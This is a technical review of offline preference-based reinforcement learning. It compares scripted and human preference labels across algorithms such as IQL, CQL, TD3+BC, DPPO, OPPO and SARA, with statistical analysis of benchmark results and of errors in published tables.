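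IQL's average scores with scripted and crowd labels are close even on tasks where the reward matters. On the four locomotion datasets where the earlier zero-reward check found the largest effects, the Markovian model averages 84.7 with scripted labels and 84.9 with crowd labels. However, crowd labels score 13 points lower on hopper-medium-expert and 17 points higher on hopper-medium-replay, and these differences offset each other in the averages.

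The claim fails for TD3+BC with the Markovian model. Crowd labels do worse than scripted labels on all nine locomotion datasets, by 23 points on average. If both kinds of label were equally good, the same kind would win on all nine datasets in only about one in 256 comparisons. On walker2d-medium, the policy trained on crowd labels scored 26.3. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) got 63.2 from plain imitation of the same data in *CORL*, the library of offline algorithms that Yuan and colleagues used.

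The labels can't be worthless, because IQL scored 78.4 on walker2d-medium with the same labels and the same type of reward model. One possible explanation is that crowd labels produce a less accurate reward than scripted ones. The errors would hurt TD3+BC more than IQL, because TD3+BC can stray slightly from the recorded actions.

Some of the other differences depend on a single dataset. With CQL and the transformer model, crowd labels lead by 3.6 points on locomotion because of hopper-medium-replay, where the score is 53.0 with crowd labels and 2.1 with scripted labels. Without that dataset, crowd labels trail by 2.4 points. With IQL and the Markovian model, scripted labels lead by 4.1 points on Adroit, almost entirely because of hammer-expert, where the score is 127.4 with scripted labels and 91.2 ± 62.3 with crowd labels (± is the standard deviation over three runs). Two runs at about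 127 and one at about 19 would produce this result, so the lead may reflect one failed run. Without hammer-expert, the two averages are 44.2 and 44.1.

### Atari games and driving

Yuan and colleagues also compared human and scripted labels on five Atari games with a discrete-action version of CQL, and on three driving tasks with IQL. The table shows game scores and driving success rates.

| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
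|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
| Driving: cruising | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Driving: left turn | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
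| Driving: cars cutting in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Driving: average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Crowd labels outperform scripted labels in all five games, an advantage Yuan and colleagues describe as consistent. But only the Breakout difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The Pong scores are nearly identical, and the Boxing and Enduro scores differ by about two points.

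Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of the game that a summed reward misses. But the instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert told annotators to choose the clip with the higher score. Many two-second Breakout clips may contain no points. If neither clip in a query does, the scripted teacher has no basis for choosing, whereas a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball. Counting the Breakout queries with equal reward sums would test this explanation.

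In the driving tasks, three quarters of the crowd labels' advantage over scripted labels comes from the left turn. Yuan and colleagues had used that task to test their worked examples and label filters, so its crowd labels may be unusually accurate. On the cutting-in task, crowd and scripted labels gave almost the same success rate.

### What three runs can distinguish

Training runs with the same data and settings give different scores because each starts from different random numbers, set by a value called the seed. The difference on hopper-medium-replay shows how much uncertainty this leaves. With IQL and the Markovian model, scripted labels scored 70.1 ± 14.3 and crowd labels 87.1 ± 6.1, a difference of 17 points. The standard error of that difference is

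$$\sqrt{\frac{14.3^2}{3} + \frac{6.1^2}{3}} \approx 9.0$$

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 standard errors, or roughly 31 points, in each direction. The interval therefore ranges from 14 points in favour of scripted labels to 48 in favour of crowd labels, so the three runs can't show which label source is better on this dataset.

On halfcheetah-medium, by contrast, three runs are enough to distinguish the two label sources. Scripted labels scored 47.0 ± 0.1 and crowd labels 43.3 ± 0.2. The difference is only 3.7 points, but it is nearly 30 times its standard error.

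As a rule of thumb, if scores from both label sources have the same standard deviation, three runs per source can establish a difference only if it exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 23 points, and detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 63 runs per source.

Averages over many datasets are more precise because some of the random errors cancel. For IQL with the Markovian model, the standard error of the difference between the two locomotion averages is about 1.5 points. The observed difference of 0.4 is therefore good evidence that the two label sets give scores within a few points of each other on average, at least for this algorithm and reward model.

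### A rerun with five seeds

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, repeated much of the comparison with the same released labels and five seeds, as baselines for a new type of reward model. The table compares the locomotion averages, again with scripted labels before the arrow and crowd labels after it. The rerun averages come from the individual scores because several of the printed averages don't match them.

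| Algorithm and reward model | Yuan and colleagues, three seeds | Pang and colleagues, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, Markovian | 73.7 → 73.3 | 73.3 → 72.4 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 75.7 |
| CQL, Markovian | 50.9 → 50.1 | 55.3 → 52.4 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 → 55.7 | 59.7 → 57.0 |
| TD3+BC, Markovian | 74.8 → 51.9 | 72.6 → 45.9 |
| TD3+BC, transformer | 63.3 → 71.8 | 63.6 → 53.8 |

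All three results with the Markovian model held up. The two label sources were again close with IQL and CQL, and crowd labels were again far behind with TD3+BC. The rerun also resolves the question about hopper-medium-replay, where crowd labels scored 91.7 ± 1.6 and scripted labels 56.5 ± 5.9. The 95% interval for the crowd labels' lead is about 28 to 42 points. On hopper-medium-expert, crowd labels again did worse, scoring 81.7 compared with 109.1 for scripted labels.

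None of the transformer results replicated as well. With TD3+BC, crowd labels scored 8.4 points higher than scripted labels in the first study, nearly three times the standard error of 2.9, but almost 10 points lower in the rerun. The largest change was on hopper-medium, where the same labels, algorithm and type of reward model scored 99.4 ± 0.9 in the first study and 22.4 ± 11.0 in the rerun.

A small standard deviation within one study does not guarantee that another group will get a similar score. With IQL and the transformer model, crowd labels scored 22.7 ± 0.8 on hopper-medium-replay in the first study and 88.8 ± 2.3 in the rerun. One possible reason is that the runs within each study shared a trained reward model. The standard deviation would then measure variation in policy training but not differences between reward models trained on the same labels. Either way, it leaves out differences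 between annotators, because both studies used a single set of crowd labels.

A more informative experiment would train a new reward model for each run on a different random half of the labels. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* would be a suitable starting point because it combines short, readable implementations of offline algorithms with a stricter evaluation protocol.

### Copied entries in the published tables

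Yuan and colleagues' tables probably contain copying errors. Their task-reward baselines for TD3+BC on the three Walker2d datasets are 80.91, 82.15 and 111.72, and both these scores and their standard deviations are identical to IQL's. Almost all the other baselines match the results that Tarasov and colleagues published from four seeds. Tarasov and colleagues' TD3+BC scores for Walker2d are 82.71, 85.62 and 110.03, and Pang and colleagues report the same values. The printed locomotion average of 76.45 matches the correct scores, so the mistake affects only the individual entries.

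The score 64.42 ± 21.52 also appears twice for hopper-medium-replay, as the task-reward baseline for TD3+BC and as IQL's score with scripted labels and the transformer model. Tarasov and colleagues report the same figure for TD3+BC, so the IQL entry is probably the wrong one. If the printed IQL average is correct, the missing score should be about 59. The correction would lower the average by less than one point, but the individual score is worth checking against the project's repository before citing it.

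### How crowd labels can beat scripted labels or the task reward

A learned reward can beat the task reward simply because its values suit the algorithm better. CQL on Adroit is the clearest example. On the expert datasets for the pen, door and hammer tasks, CQL scored −1.4, −0.3 and 0.3 with the task reward, and 121.1, 102.6 and 117.7 with crowd labels and the Markovian model. Human insight cannot explain the gain, because scripted labels based on the same task reward did just as well, with 138.3, 103.9 and 120.2. Plain imitation scored 109.7, 105.4 and 126.8 in Tarasov and colleagues' tests, so the learned rewards may have done little more than stop CQL from failing.

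Tarasov and colleagues found CQL extremely sensitive to its settings, and whether a setting works can depend on the size of the reward. Suppose CQL's penalty lowers the estimated value of an unrecorded action by 10, and each future step counts 1% less than the one before. A steady reward of 0.5 per step then adds up to a value of 50, and a reward of 10 per step adds up to 1,000. The same penalty is 20% of the value in the first case and 1% in the second. Researchers should therefore rescale the task reward and retune the algorithm before concluding that labels work better than the task reward.

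Human labels may also provide denser guidance, particularly in AntMaze, where people can reward progress before the ant reaches its goal. With CQL and the Markovian model, crowd labels scored 60.3 on medium-play, 47.0 on medium-diverse and 44.5 on large-play, compared with 8.0, 17.5 and 1.7 for scripted labels.

These scores seem to support the explanation, but other results with the same scripted labels weaken it. CQL with the transformer model scored 62.4 and 63.3 on the two medium mazes, so the scripted labels did contain enough information to solve them. With IQL and the Markovian model, crowd labels scored higher on large-play (49.9 to 40.8), but scripted labels scored higher on large-diverse (49.2 to 22.0). If denser guidance were the main advantage of human labels, they should have scored higher on both large mazes.

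Human labels can also penalise a fall that has only just begun, which barely affects scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that scripted labels are short-sighted. The best evidence is the large advantage of crowd labels on hopper-medium-replay, which recurred in the rerun. Luu and colleagues also found scripted labels ineffective on this dataset, even in large numbers, and used Kim and colleagues' expert labels instead. But they also report a score of 91.3 on it for a reference run described as using computed labels, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The run may have used human labels for this dataset.

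The explanation fits Walker2d less well, although that robot can also fall. On walker2d-medium-replay, crowd labels did slightly worse than scripted ones with IQL and the Markovian model in both studies. A direct test would be to have the scripted teacher also count the reward the robot earned in the 100 steps after each clip. The recorded data include those steps, except where the episode ended. If the change improves the scripted result on hopper-medium-replay, falls are probably the reason for the difference.

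HalfCheetah is a useful contrast because its rubric penalizes a flipped robot even though a flip never ends the episode. With the Markovian model, scripted labels beat crowd labels in 17 of the 18 HalfCheetah comparisons across the two studies. This could be because annotators preferred better form to some extra speed, but ordinary labelling mistakes would also lower the scores. Videos of the policies would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

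### Ten human labels against ten scripted ones

In 2026, Luu and colleagues made a smaller comparison with much less feedback. Their method uses a video model to extend ten labels to thousands of other pairs. They ran it with scripted and human labels on seven datasets, with five runs each. The human labels for the locomotion datasets came from Kim and colleagues, and four people without a robotics background labelled the Meta-World data. The table gives normalised scores for the locomotion datasets and success rates in per cent for the other four tasks.

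| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |
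| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The overall difference of about 3 points comes entirely from the two Walker2d datasets. On the other five, human labels are slightly ahead on average. The Meta-World results are encouraging because these tasks passed a version of the constant-reward check. On the door-opening task, for example, the success rate was 79% with the true reward but about 60% with a zero reward or plain imitation.

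On walker2d-medium-expert, human labels gave a lower score than either imitation or a zero reward, both of which scored about 100, so the ten labels seem to have made the policy worse as measured by the task reward. With so few labels, a couple of unrepresentative pairs could be responsible, and the video model could have spread their influence to thousands of other pairs. The experiment is worth repeating with several different sets of ten.

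On hopper-medium-expert, crowd labels did much worse than scripted ones with IQL and the Markovian model in both earlier studies, but Kim and colleagues' expert labels did at least as well as scripted ones. This suggests that the weakness is specific to that set of crowd labels, although Luu and colleagues also used a different learning method.

The average leaves out hopper-medium-replay, where Luu and colleagues replaced scripted labels with human ones because the scripted labels worked poorly. Their method scored 91.1 there with the human labels. If that dataset were included, scripted labels would need to score at least 69 on it to keep the higher average.

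### Apple's online experiment

In their online study at Apple, Metcalf and colleagues also compared policies trained on the two kinds of label. The table shows average scores over ten runs, with the score for scripted labels before the arrow and the score for crowd labels after it. A score of 1 again means the policy did as well as one trained on the task reward.

| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
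| 20,000 steps after the first round of labels | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 1.01 |
| Full experiment, steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.42 → 0.40 |
| Full experiment, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.96 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.53 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because both sources labelled exactly the same clips. Crowd labels did better on standing and walking, though Metcalf and colleagues report averages at this stage without any measure of variation. But over the whole labelling period the two sources were practically equal, and after the last labels arrived at step 190,000, scripted labels did better on all three tasks, by far the most on standing.

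Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide the policy well once its behaviour resembles the goal. This is plausible because differences between two nearly correct movements can be hard to see, but the labels only partly support it. The share of crowd labels that matched scripted ones fell in the last two rounds for walking. For standing, where the policies diverged most, it rose slightly, and annotators agreed with one another more than they had earlier. Their agreement should have fallen if they had been struggling to tell the clips apart.

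The crowd and the scripted teacher also judged different clips after the first round, because each policy generated its own behaviour. One policy may have produced pairs of clips that were more informative about how to improve, in which case some of the final difference would come from the clips rather than the labels.

The timing suggests that the cause could be the end of labelling rather than a decline in people's judgement. Until step 190,000, each round of labels could correct mistakes in the learned reward. After that, the policy trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward and could exploit any mistakes that remained. Scripted labels follow the task reward exactly, so a reward model trained on them may have been more accurate for new behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues also say that the crowd's reward did not generalise as well.

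The crowd annotators may also have shared an idea of what standing well looks like that the task reward did not capture. A policy that learned this idea could level off at 0.61 on the task reward and still satisfy them. New evaluators could check this by comparing videos of the two standing policies.

Metcalf and colleagues computed a scripted label for every pair that the crowd judged, so they could already test some of these explanations. They could train one reward model on the crowd's labels and another on the scripted labels for the same pairs, then train a new policy with each. If the scripted labels still led to a much better standing policy, different clips could not explain the gap. Testing the effect of ending the labelling would require collecting new human labels after step 190,000.

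## Which methods keep their advantage on human labels

If human labels lower every method's score by about the same amount, scripted labels can still show which method is best. They mislead only when the methods' ranking changes, so a change in ranking matters more to anyone choosing a method than a change in scores.

The clearest change in ranking comes from a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, who compared three reward models on 12 datasets, once with scripted labels and once with their own. The models were the Markovian model, the transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a segment step by step and keeps a running memory. They trained every policy with IQL and did eight runs per method. The table gives average normalised scores, and success rates in per cent for Robomimic.

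| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (4 datasets) | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| AntMaze (4) | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Robomimic (4) | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robomimic | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On locomotion, the LSTM scored highest with scripted labels, and the transformer was level with the Markovian model. With human labels, the transformer led the LSTM by 13 points and the Markovian model by 21. The LSTM's lead with scripted labels is uncertain, at 5.5 points with a standard error of about 4.4. The growth in the transformer's lead over the Markovian model is much better established, at about 21 points with a standard error of 6. These standard errors reflect variation between training runs but not between sets of labels.

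All of the change comes from the two Hopper datasets, where with human labels the Markovian average fell from 71 to 35 and the LSTM's from 79 to 48, while the transformer's rose from 67 to 77. On the two Walker2d datasets, the three averages are within 6 points of one another with either kind of label.

The Markovian model's worst locomotion result was 11.6 ± 30.3, on hopper-medium-replay with human labels. One run at about 92 and seven near zero would produce these figures. If so, the human labels made training fail in most runs rather than making every policy slightly worse.

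The order of the models stayed the same on AntMaze and Robomimic. On AntMaze, the transformer led with both kinds of labels, and its lead over the LSTM grew from 11 points with scripted labels to 25 with human labels. Its average there stayed about the same, but human labels raised its score on large-play from 23 to 42 and lowered it on large-diverse from 45 to 20. On Robomimic, all three models lost 3 to 5 points, and the gaps between the transformer and the Markovian model are too small to rank them.

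### How the transformer reward model works

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a single total for each segment. The Markovian model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The transformer model gets its total as follows:

1. It converts the state and action at each of the segment's $H$ steps into vectors.
2. A transformer processes these vectors so that its output for step $t$ reflects everything up to that step and nothing after it.
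3. A final layer turns each output into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, $q_t$ and $k_t$.
4. The products of these vectors give each step a weight $w_t$, which can depend on the whole segment.
5. The weighted total $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}$$

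and they add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the step rewards.

Suppose a steady walker gets rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over three steps, and a faster walker that topples at the end gets 1, 1 and −0.2. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the model ranks the faster walker higher. If the model instead weights the faster walker's steps 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, that walker's average drops to 0.28 and the steady walker ranks higher. The model can therefore reproduce the judgement of a person who cares mostly about the fall.

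But the weights aren't used directly to train the policy. To relabel the dataset, Kim and colleagues give the model the last $H$ steps and use only $\hat r_t$ for the latest one. In the example, the toppling walker would still collect 1.8 over the three steps, more than the steady walker's 1.5. The weights can thus account for a person's dislike of a clip even if the reward doesn't penalise the fall enough. The model may make up for this if it learns to use its memory of earlier steps to lower the reward as soon as a fall begins.

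It isn't clear whether the memory or the weights give the transformer its advantage. The LSTM also has a memory but weights all steps equally, and it lost 15 points on locomotion with human labels, so memory alone did not prevent the drop. But the two networks also differ in other ways. Training the transformer with every weight fixed at $1/H$ would isolate the effect of the weights.

Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for two AntMaze clips. The weights rose sharply when one ant turned towards the goal and when the other flipped over. A person would notice these events too, but a few chosen clips can't show how often the weights behave this way.

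A reward that depends on earlier steps also creates a mismatch, because the IQL policy receives only the current state and can't distinguish moments that have the same state but different rewards. Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the policy's input. This lowered the transformer's average from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion and from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze, which they attribute to IQL's settings having been tuned for ordinary rewards. The LSTM's averages also fell, to 51.9 and 20.0, so the transformer still scored higher.

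### Does the advantage carry over to crowd labels?

Yuan and colleagues built their own version of the transformer model and compared it with a Markovian one on their crowd labels. Pang and colleagues later reran both. The table shows the transformer's lead in points on locomotion; a negative number means the Markovian model is ahead.

| Study and algorithm | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
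| Kim and colleagues, IQL | +0.5 | +21.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, IQL | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL | +1.2 | +5.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3+BC | −11.5 | +19.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, IQL | −11.4 | +3.3 |
| Pang and colleagues, CQL | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, TD3+BC | −9.0 | +7.9 |

The transformer's relative position improved by at least 4 points in five of the seven rows and hardly changed in the other two. This is good evidence that scripted labels understate the transformer's value, though it is weaker than seven independent results would be because all the crowd rows use the same labels.

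The Markovian model leads on human labels in only one row, Yuan and colleagues' IQL result. That lead depends on hopper-medium-replay, where the transformer's score rose from 22.7 to 88.8 in the rerun. Without that dataset, the transformer leads by 3.3 points, so the Markovian model's lead probably reflects one poor reward model.

With TD3+BC, the ranking reversed in both studies, mainly because the Markovian model did so badly with crowd labels.

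With IQL, the transformer's advantage on crowd labels is at most a few points, far less than the 21 that Kim and colleagues found. The two groups differed in who labelled the clips, how many queries they collected, how long the clips were and how they built the models. AntMaze helps to narrow down the cause, because both groups used IQL on the same four medium and large mazes:

| Average over four mazes | Markovian, scripted | Transformer, scripted | Markovian, human | Transformer, human |
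|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 26.3 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 57.5 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 51.1 |

The transformer scored about 50 in every case. The Markovian model scored about 31 points higher in Yuan and colleagues' study than in Kim and colleagues', with both scripted and human labels. Different annotators cannot explain this gap, because it also appears when a program gives the labels. The transformer's large advantage in Kim and colleagues' AntMaze results therefore seems to come from a weak Markovian model rather than anything peculiar to human judgement.

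Several things could have strengthened Yuan and colleagues' Markovian model. They had 2,000 queries for each maze, while Kim and colleagues had 100 for each medium maze and 1,000 for each large one. Yuan and colleagues' clips were also twice as long, so more of them would have shown an ant making clear progress or reaching the goal. Finally, they combined three Markovian networks, which tends to smooth out individual networks' mistakes, but used only one transformer, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the transformer.

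Researchers could separate some of these causes by training both reward models on random subsets of 100 and 500 queries from the released crowd labels, with one network and with three. Four datasets with five runs each would require 160 policies. Kim and colleagues report about an hour of training per policy on one consumer graphics card, so this would take about a week on a single machine. If the transformer's advantage appeared only with small subsets, researchers with thousands of labels could use the simpler model.

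A second rerun supports the original result, though with a smaller margin. In 2023, An and colleagues ran the official transformer code with Kim and colleagues' labels and five seeds. On the three Hopper and Walker2d datasets where they used the full label sets, the transformer averaged 79.1, compared with 87.9 in the original paper. Most of the drop came from hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 59.7 ± 25.8 instead of 84.5 ± 4.1. The Markovian model averaged 59.2 on these three datasets in the original paper, about 20 points below the transformer's rerun score, but An and colleagues did not rerun it, and its score might have changed too.

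### DPPO: learning a policy directly from preferences

An and colleagues ran the transformer as a baseline for their method, DPPO (direct preference-based policy optimization), which has two stages and no reward model. They argue that preferences are easier to predict than the underlying rewards because the training data contain preferences but not rewards.

In the first stage, a transformer learns to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. An extra loss term pushes the prediction towards 0.5 when the two segments come from the same recording and start only a few steps apart. Nobody could tell such segments apart, but without the extra term the predictor sometimes rated them very differently.

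In the second stage, the predictor labels random pairs from the whole dataset, and the policy learns to act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. The distance $d(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average difference between the actions that policy $\pi$ would take and those recorded in segment $\sigma$. With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the rejected one, the policy's loss is

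$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\left(-d(\pi, \sigma^+)\right)}{\exp\left(-d(\pi, \sigma^+)\right) + \exp\left(-\lambda\, d(\pi, \sigma^-)\right)}$$

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 keeps the policy near the data. Suppose the policy's distance is 0.5 to the preferred segment and 1.0 to the rejected one. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.47 and stays there if both distances grow by 1, so the policy could drift away from the data without penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same drift raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.97. With $\lambda = 0$, the rejected segment has no effect and the method only imitates preferred segments.

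The second stage uses the predicted preference but ignores the predictor's confidence, so a pair with a predicted probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. An and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that the method cannot account for labelling mistakes.

They tested DPPO with expert labels, partly Kim and colleagues' and partly their own, over five runs:

| Tasks | DPPO | Transformer reward, IQL | Transformer reward, CQL | Task reward, IQL |
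|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 |
| Adroit pen (2) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen (2) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 |

DPPO has the best average among the methods that learn from preferences, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On locomotion, more than half of the 11-point lead over IQL comes from hopper-medium-expert, where DPPO scored 107.2 and IQL with the transformer reward scored 67.8 ± 32.3. On the other five datasets, the lead averages 5.5 points.

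DPPO averaged 75.7 on the two pen tasks, 23 points more than IQL trained on the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that methods which estimate the value of actions struggle to control a hand with 24 joints. But their IQL baseline was probably weak, because Yuan and colleagues report 78.5 and 83.4 for IQL with the task reward on the same tasks, an average of 81. Yuan and colleagues' transformer model also averaged 64 with crowd labels, 16 points more than An and colleagues' transformer baseline. DPPO may still be better than the transformer method on these tasks, but not by the 28 points in the table.

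On Kitchen, simpler methods came close to DPPO. When An and colleagues added their smoothing term to the transformer reward model, IQL's average rose from 44.1 to 49.4. On Kitchen-partial, imitating the 10% of recordings with the highest learned reward scored 53.4, compared with DPPO's 49.4. This contradicts their statement that DPPO outperformed the imitation baselines on every task, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

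An and colleagues also repeated the comparison with scripted labels. DPPO again had the best average, and IQL with the transformer reward and DPPO both performed much as they had with human labels. CQL with the transformer reward did much worse, which An and colleagues take as evidence that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable. However, the order of the three methods stayed the same, so the evidence concerns only their scores.

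The drop in CQL's score resembles Yuan and colleagues' result on hopper-medium-replay, where CQL using a transformer reward failed with scripted labels but not with crowd labels. In Pang and colleagues' rerun, however, CQL's average locomotion score using the transformer was slightly higher with scripted labels. CQL sometimes fails completely with a learned reward, but it is not yet clear whether scripted labels make this more likely.

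### OPPO: searching for the behaviour people prefer

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, proposed another method without a reward model, called OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization). They argue that a single number per step can't carry all the information in a preference. OPPO describes each recording with a short list of numbers instead:

1. An encoder compresses a recording into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers, or 8 for HalfCheetah.
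2. A policy receives $z$ along with the recent states and actions, and learns to reproduce the recording.
3. A separate vector $z^*$, which represents ideal behaviour, moves closer to the vectors of preferred recordings and away from those of rejected ones.
4. At test time, the policy receives $z^*$ and acts accordingly.

The loss for step 3 is

$$L = \max\left(\lVert z^* - z^+ \rVert - \lVert z^* - z^- \rVert + m,\ 0\right)$$

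where $z^+$ and $z^-$ describe the preferred and rejected recordings and the margin $m$ is 1. If $z^*$ is 2.0 away from the preferred recording and 2.5 from the rejected one, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the rejected recording is at least 1 further away than the preferred one.

In the published formula, a tie makes $z^+$ and $z^-$ identical, so the loss is always 1 and the model learns nothing from the query. OPPO therefore ignores any information in tie labels, which a standard reward model would use, but those labels also can't distort training when annotators answered "equal" because they couldn't decide.

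The policy scored higher with the learned target $z^*$ than with the vector of the highest-scoring recorded episode, averaging 79.7 versus 64.7 on nine locomotion datasets with scripted labels.

Kang and colleagues then tested OPPO on Kim and colleagues' human labels, with three runs per dataset. OPPO averaged 95.6 on locomotion and 88.9% on Robomimic, compared with 83.7 and 74.7% for the transformer reward model with IQL. Much of the gain came from hopper-medium-expert (107.8 against 69.0) and the can task with six operators' data (86.7% against 50.5%).

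These comparisons don't show that skipping the reward model caused the improvement, because the policies also differ. OPPO's policy is a transformer that uses the last 20 steps, while the IQL policy uses only the current state. A fairer comparison is with the Decision Transformer, a similar kind of policy that is given a total reward to aim for. Kang and colleagues trained one with a learned reward and scripted labels, and it averaged 75.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, only 4 points below OPPO. They left it out of the comparison on human labels, so whether OPPO keeps its lead there is unknown.

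OPPO's own scores are easier to compare. On the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets with human labels, it averaged 93.4 with 50,000 scripted labels and 95.6 with 100 to 500 human ones. Kang and colleagues also tested it on hopper-medium-replay with 500 scripted labels, matching the size of the human set. OPPO scored 68.5 ± 22.8 with those and 93.1 ± 1.3 with the human labels. Three runs are too few to establish the difference, and the other evidence on this dataset is mixed. IQL with a Markovian reward scored higher with crowd labels than with scripted ones in both studies of those labels. However, all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models scored higher with scripted labels than with the human labels that OPPO used.

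### Pooling the winners and losers

Two newer methods still learn a reward, but they put all the preferred segments in one group and all the rejected ones in another instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each pair. They then reward behaviour that resembles the preferred group.

Pang and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to identify random noise that has been added to data, and it does this best for data like its training examples. Their method, DPR, adds noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded state and action and measures how well the network's estimate $\epsilon_\phi$ matches it:

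$$D(s, a) = \exp\left(-\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi \rVert^2\right)$$

Training pushes $D$ towards 1 for steps from preferred segments and towards 0 for steps from rejected ones. The reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, averaged over different amounts of noise. For example, a squared error of 0.2 gives a $D$ of 0.82 and a reward of 1.71, while an error of 1.0 gives a $D$ of 0.37 and a reward of 0.46.

This treats every step of a preferred segment as good, even though the segment may only have been better than a worse one. To address this, Pang and colleagues propose a second version, C-DPR, which runs the network twice, once with the step labeled as preferred and once with it labeled as rejected, and compares the two errors. But its loss is one sum over preferred segments and another over rejected ones. Shuffling the rejected segments among the pairs would leave the loss unchanged, so this version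 also makes no use of which segment was preferred to which.

Ignoring which segments were paired loses information even when every label is correct. Suppose segment quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the better segment always wins. A randomly chosen winner is then better than a randomly chosen loser from a different pair only five times out of six. For example, a segment of quality 0.3 that beat one of 0.1 counts as good, even though it is worse than a segment of 0.7 that counts as bad because it lost to one of 0.9.

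Pang and colleagues report that diffusion rewards nevertheless outperformed Markovian and transformer rewards in experiments that included crowd labels for the locomotion and Adroit tasks. The size of any such gain depends heavily on which baseline scores a reader uses. For example, with TD3+BC and crowd labels, a new reward that averaged 60 on locomotion would fall below the transformer's 71.8 in Yuan and colleagues' study but above its 53.8 in the rerun. Pang and colleagues sensibly print the earlier scores next to their own.

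*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) introduced SARA, which pools segments in order to tolerate wrong labels. One transformer converts each segment into a vector. A second transformer combines many of these vectors into a single summary of the group. During training, the method splits each group randomly in half and learns to make the two preferred halves similar to each other and different from the rejected halves. Tied segments go into both groups. The reward is then

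$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*_p)$$

where $z^*_p$ summarises all the preferred segments, $z_t$ describes the agent's behaviour up to step $t$, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Because the halves change in every round of training, the network can't succeed by memorising individual labels. A flipped label only swaps one pair of segments between the groups. In the example with evenly spread quality, when all labels are correct, the preferred group averages 0.67 and the rejected group 0.33. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the averages become 0.60 and 0.40, and the better group is still easy to recognise. At 40%, they are 0.53 and 0.47, which leaves little to learn from.

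Experiments comparing SARA with rival methods started from human labels and randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of them. SARA's returns stayed stable up to 20%, while some rivals' returns fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse, though SARA generally remained competitive. The true error rates were probably higher, because human labelers also make mistakes. If 10% of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 26%.

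Across 24 combinations of task and condition, SARA's advantage over each rival was statistically significant at the 1% level. The test probably overstates the certainty, because the 24 results are not independent. The same tasks and labels recur at several error rates. Some rivals did better than SARA on some datasets when few labels were wrong.

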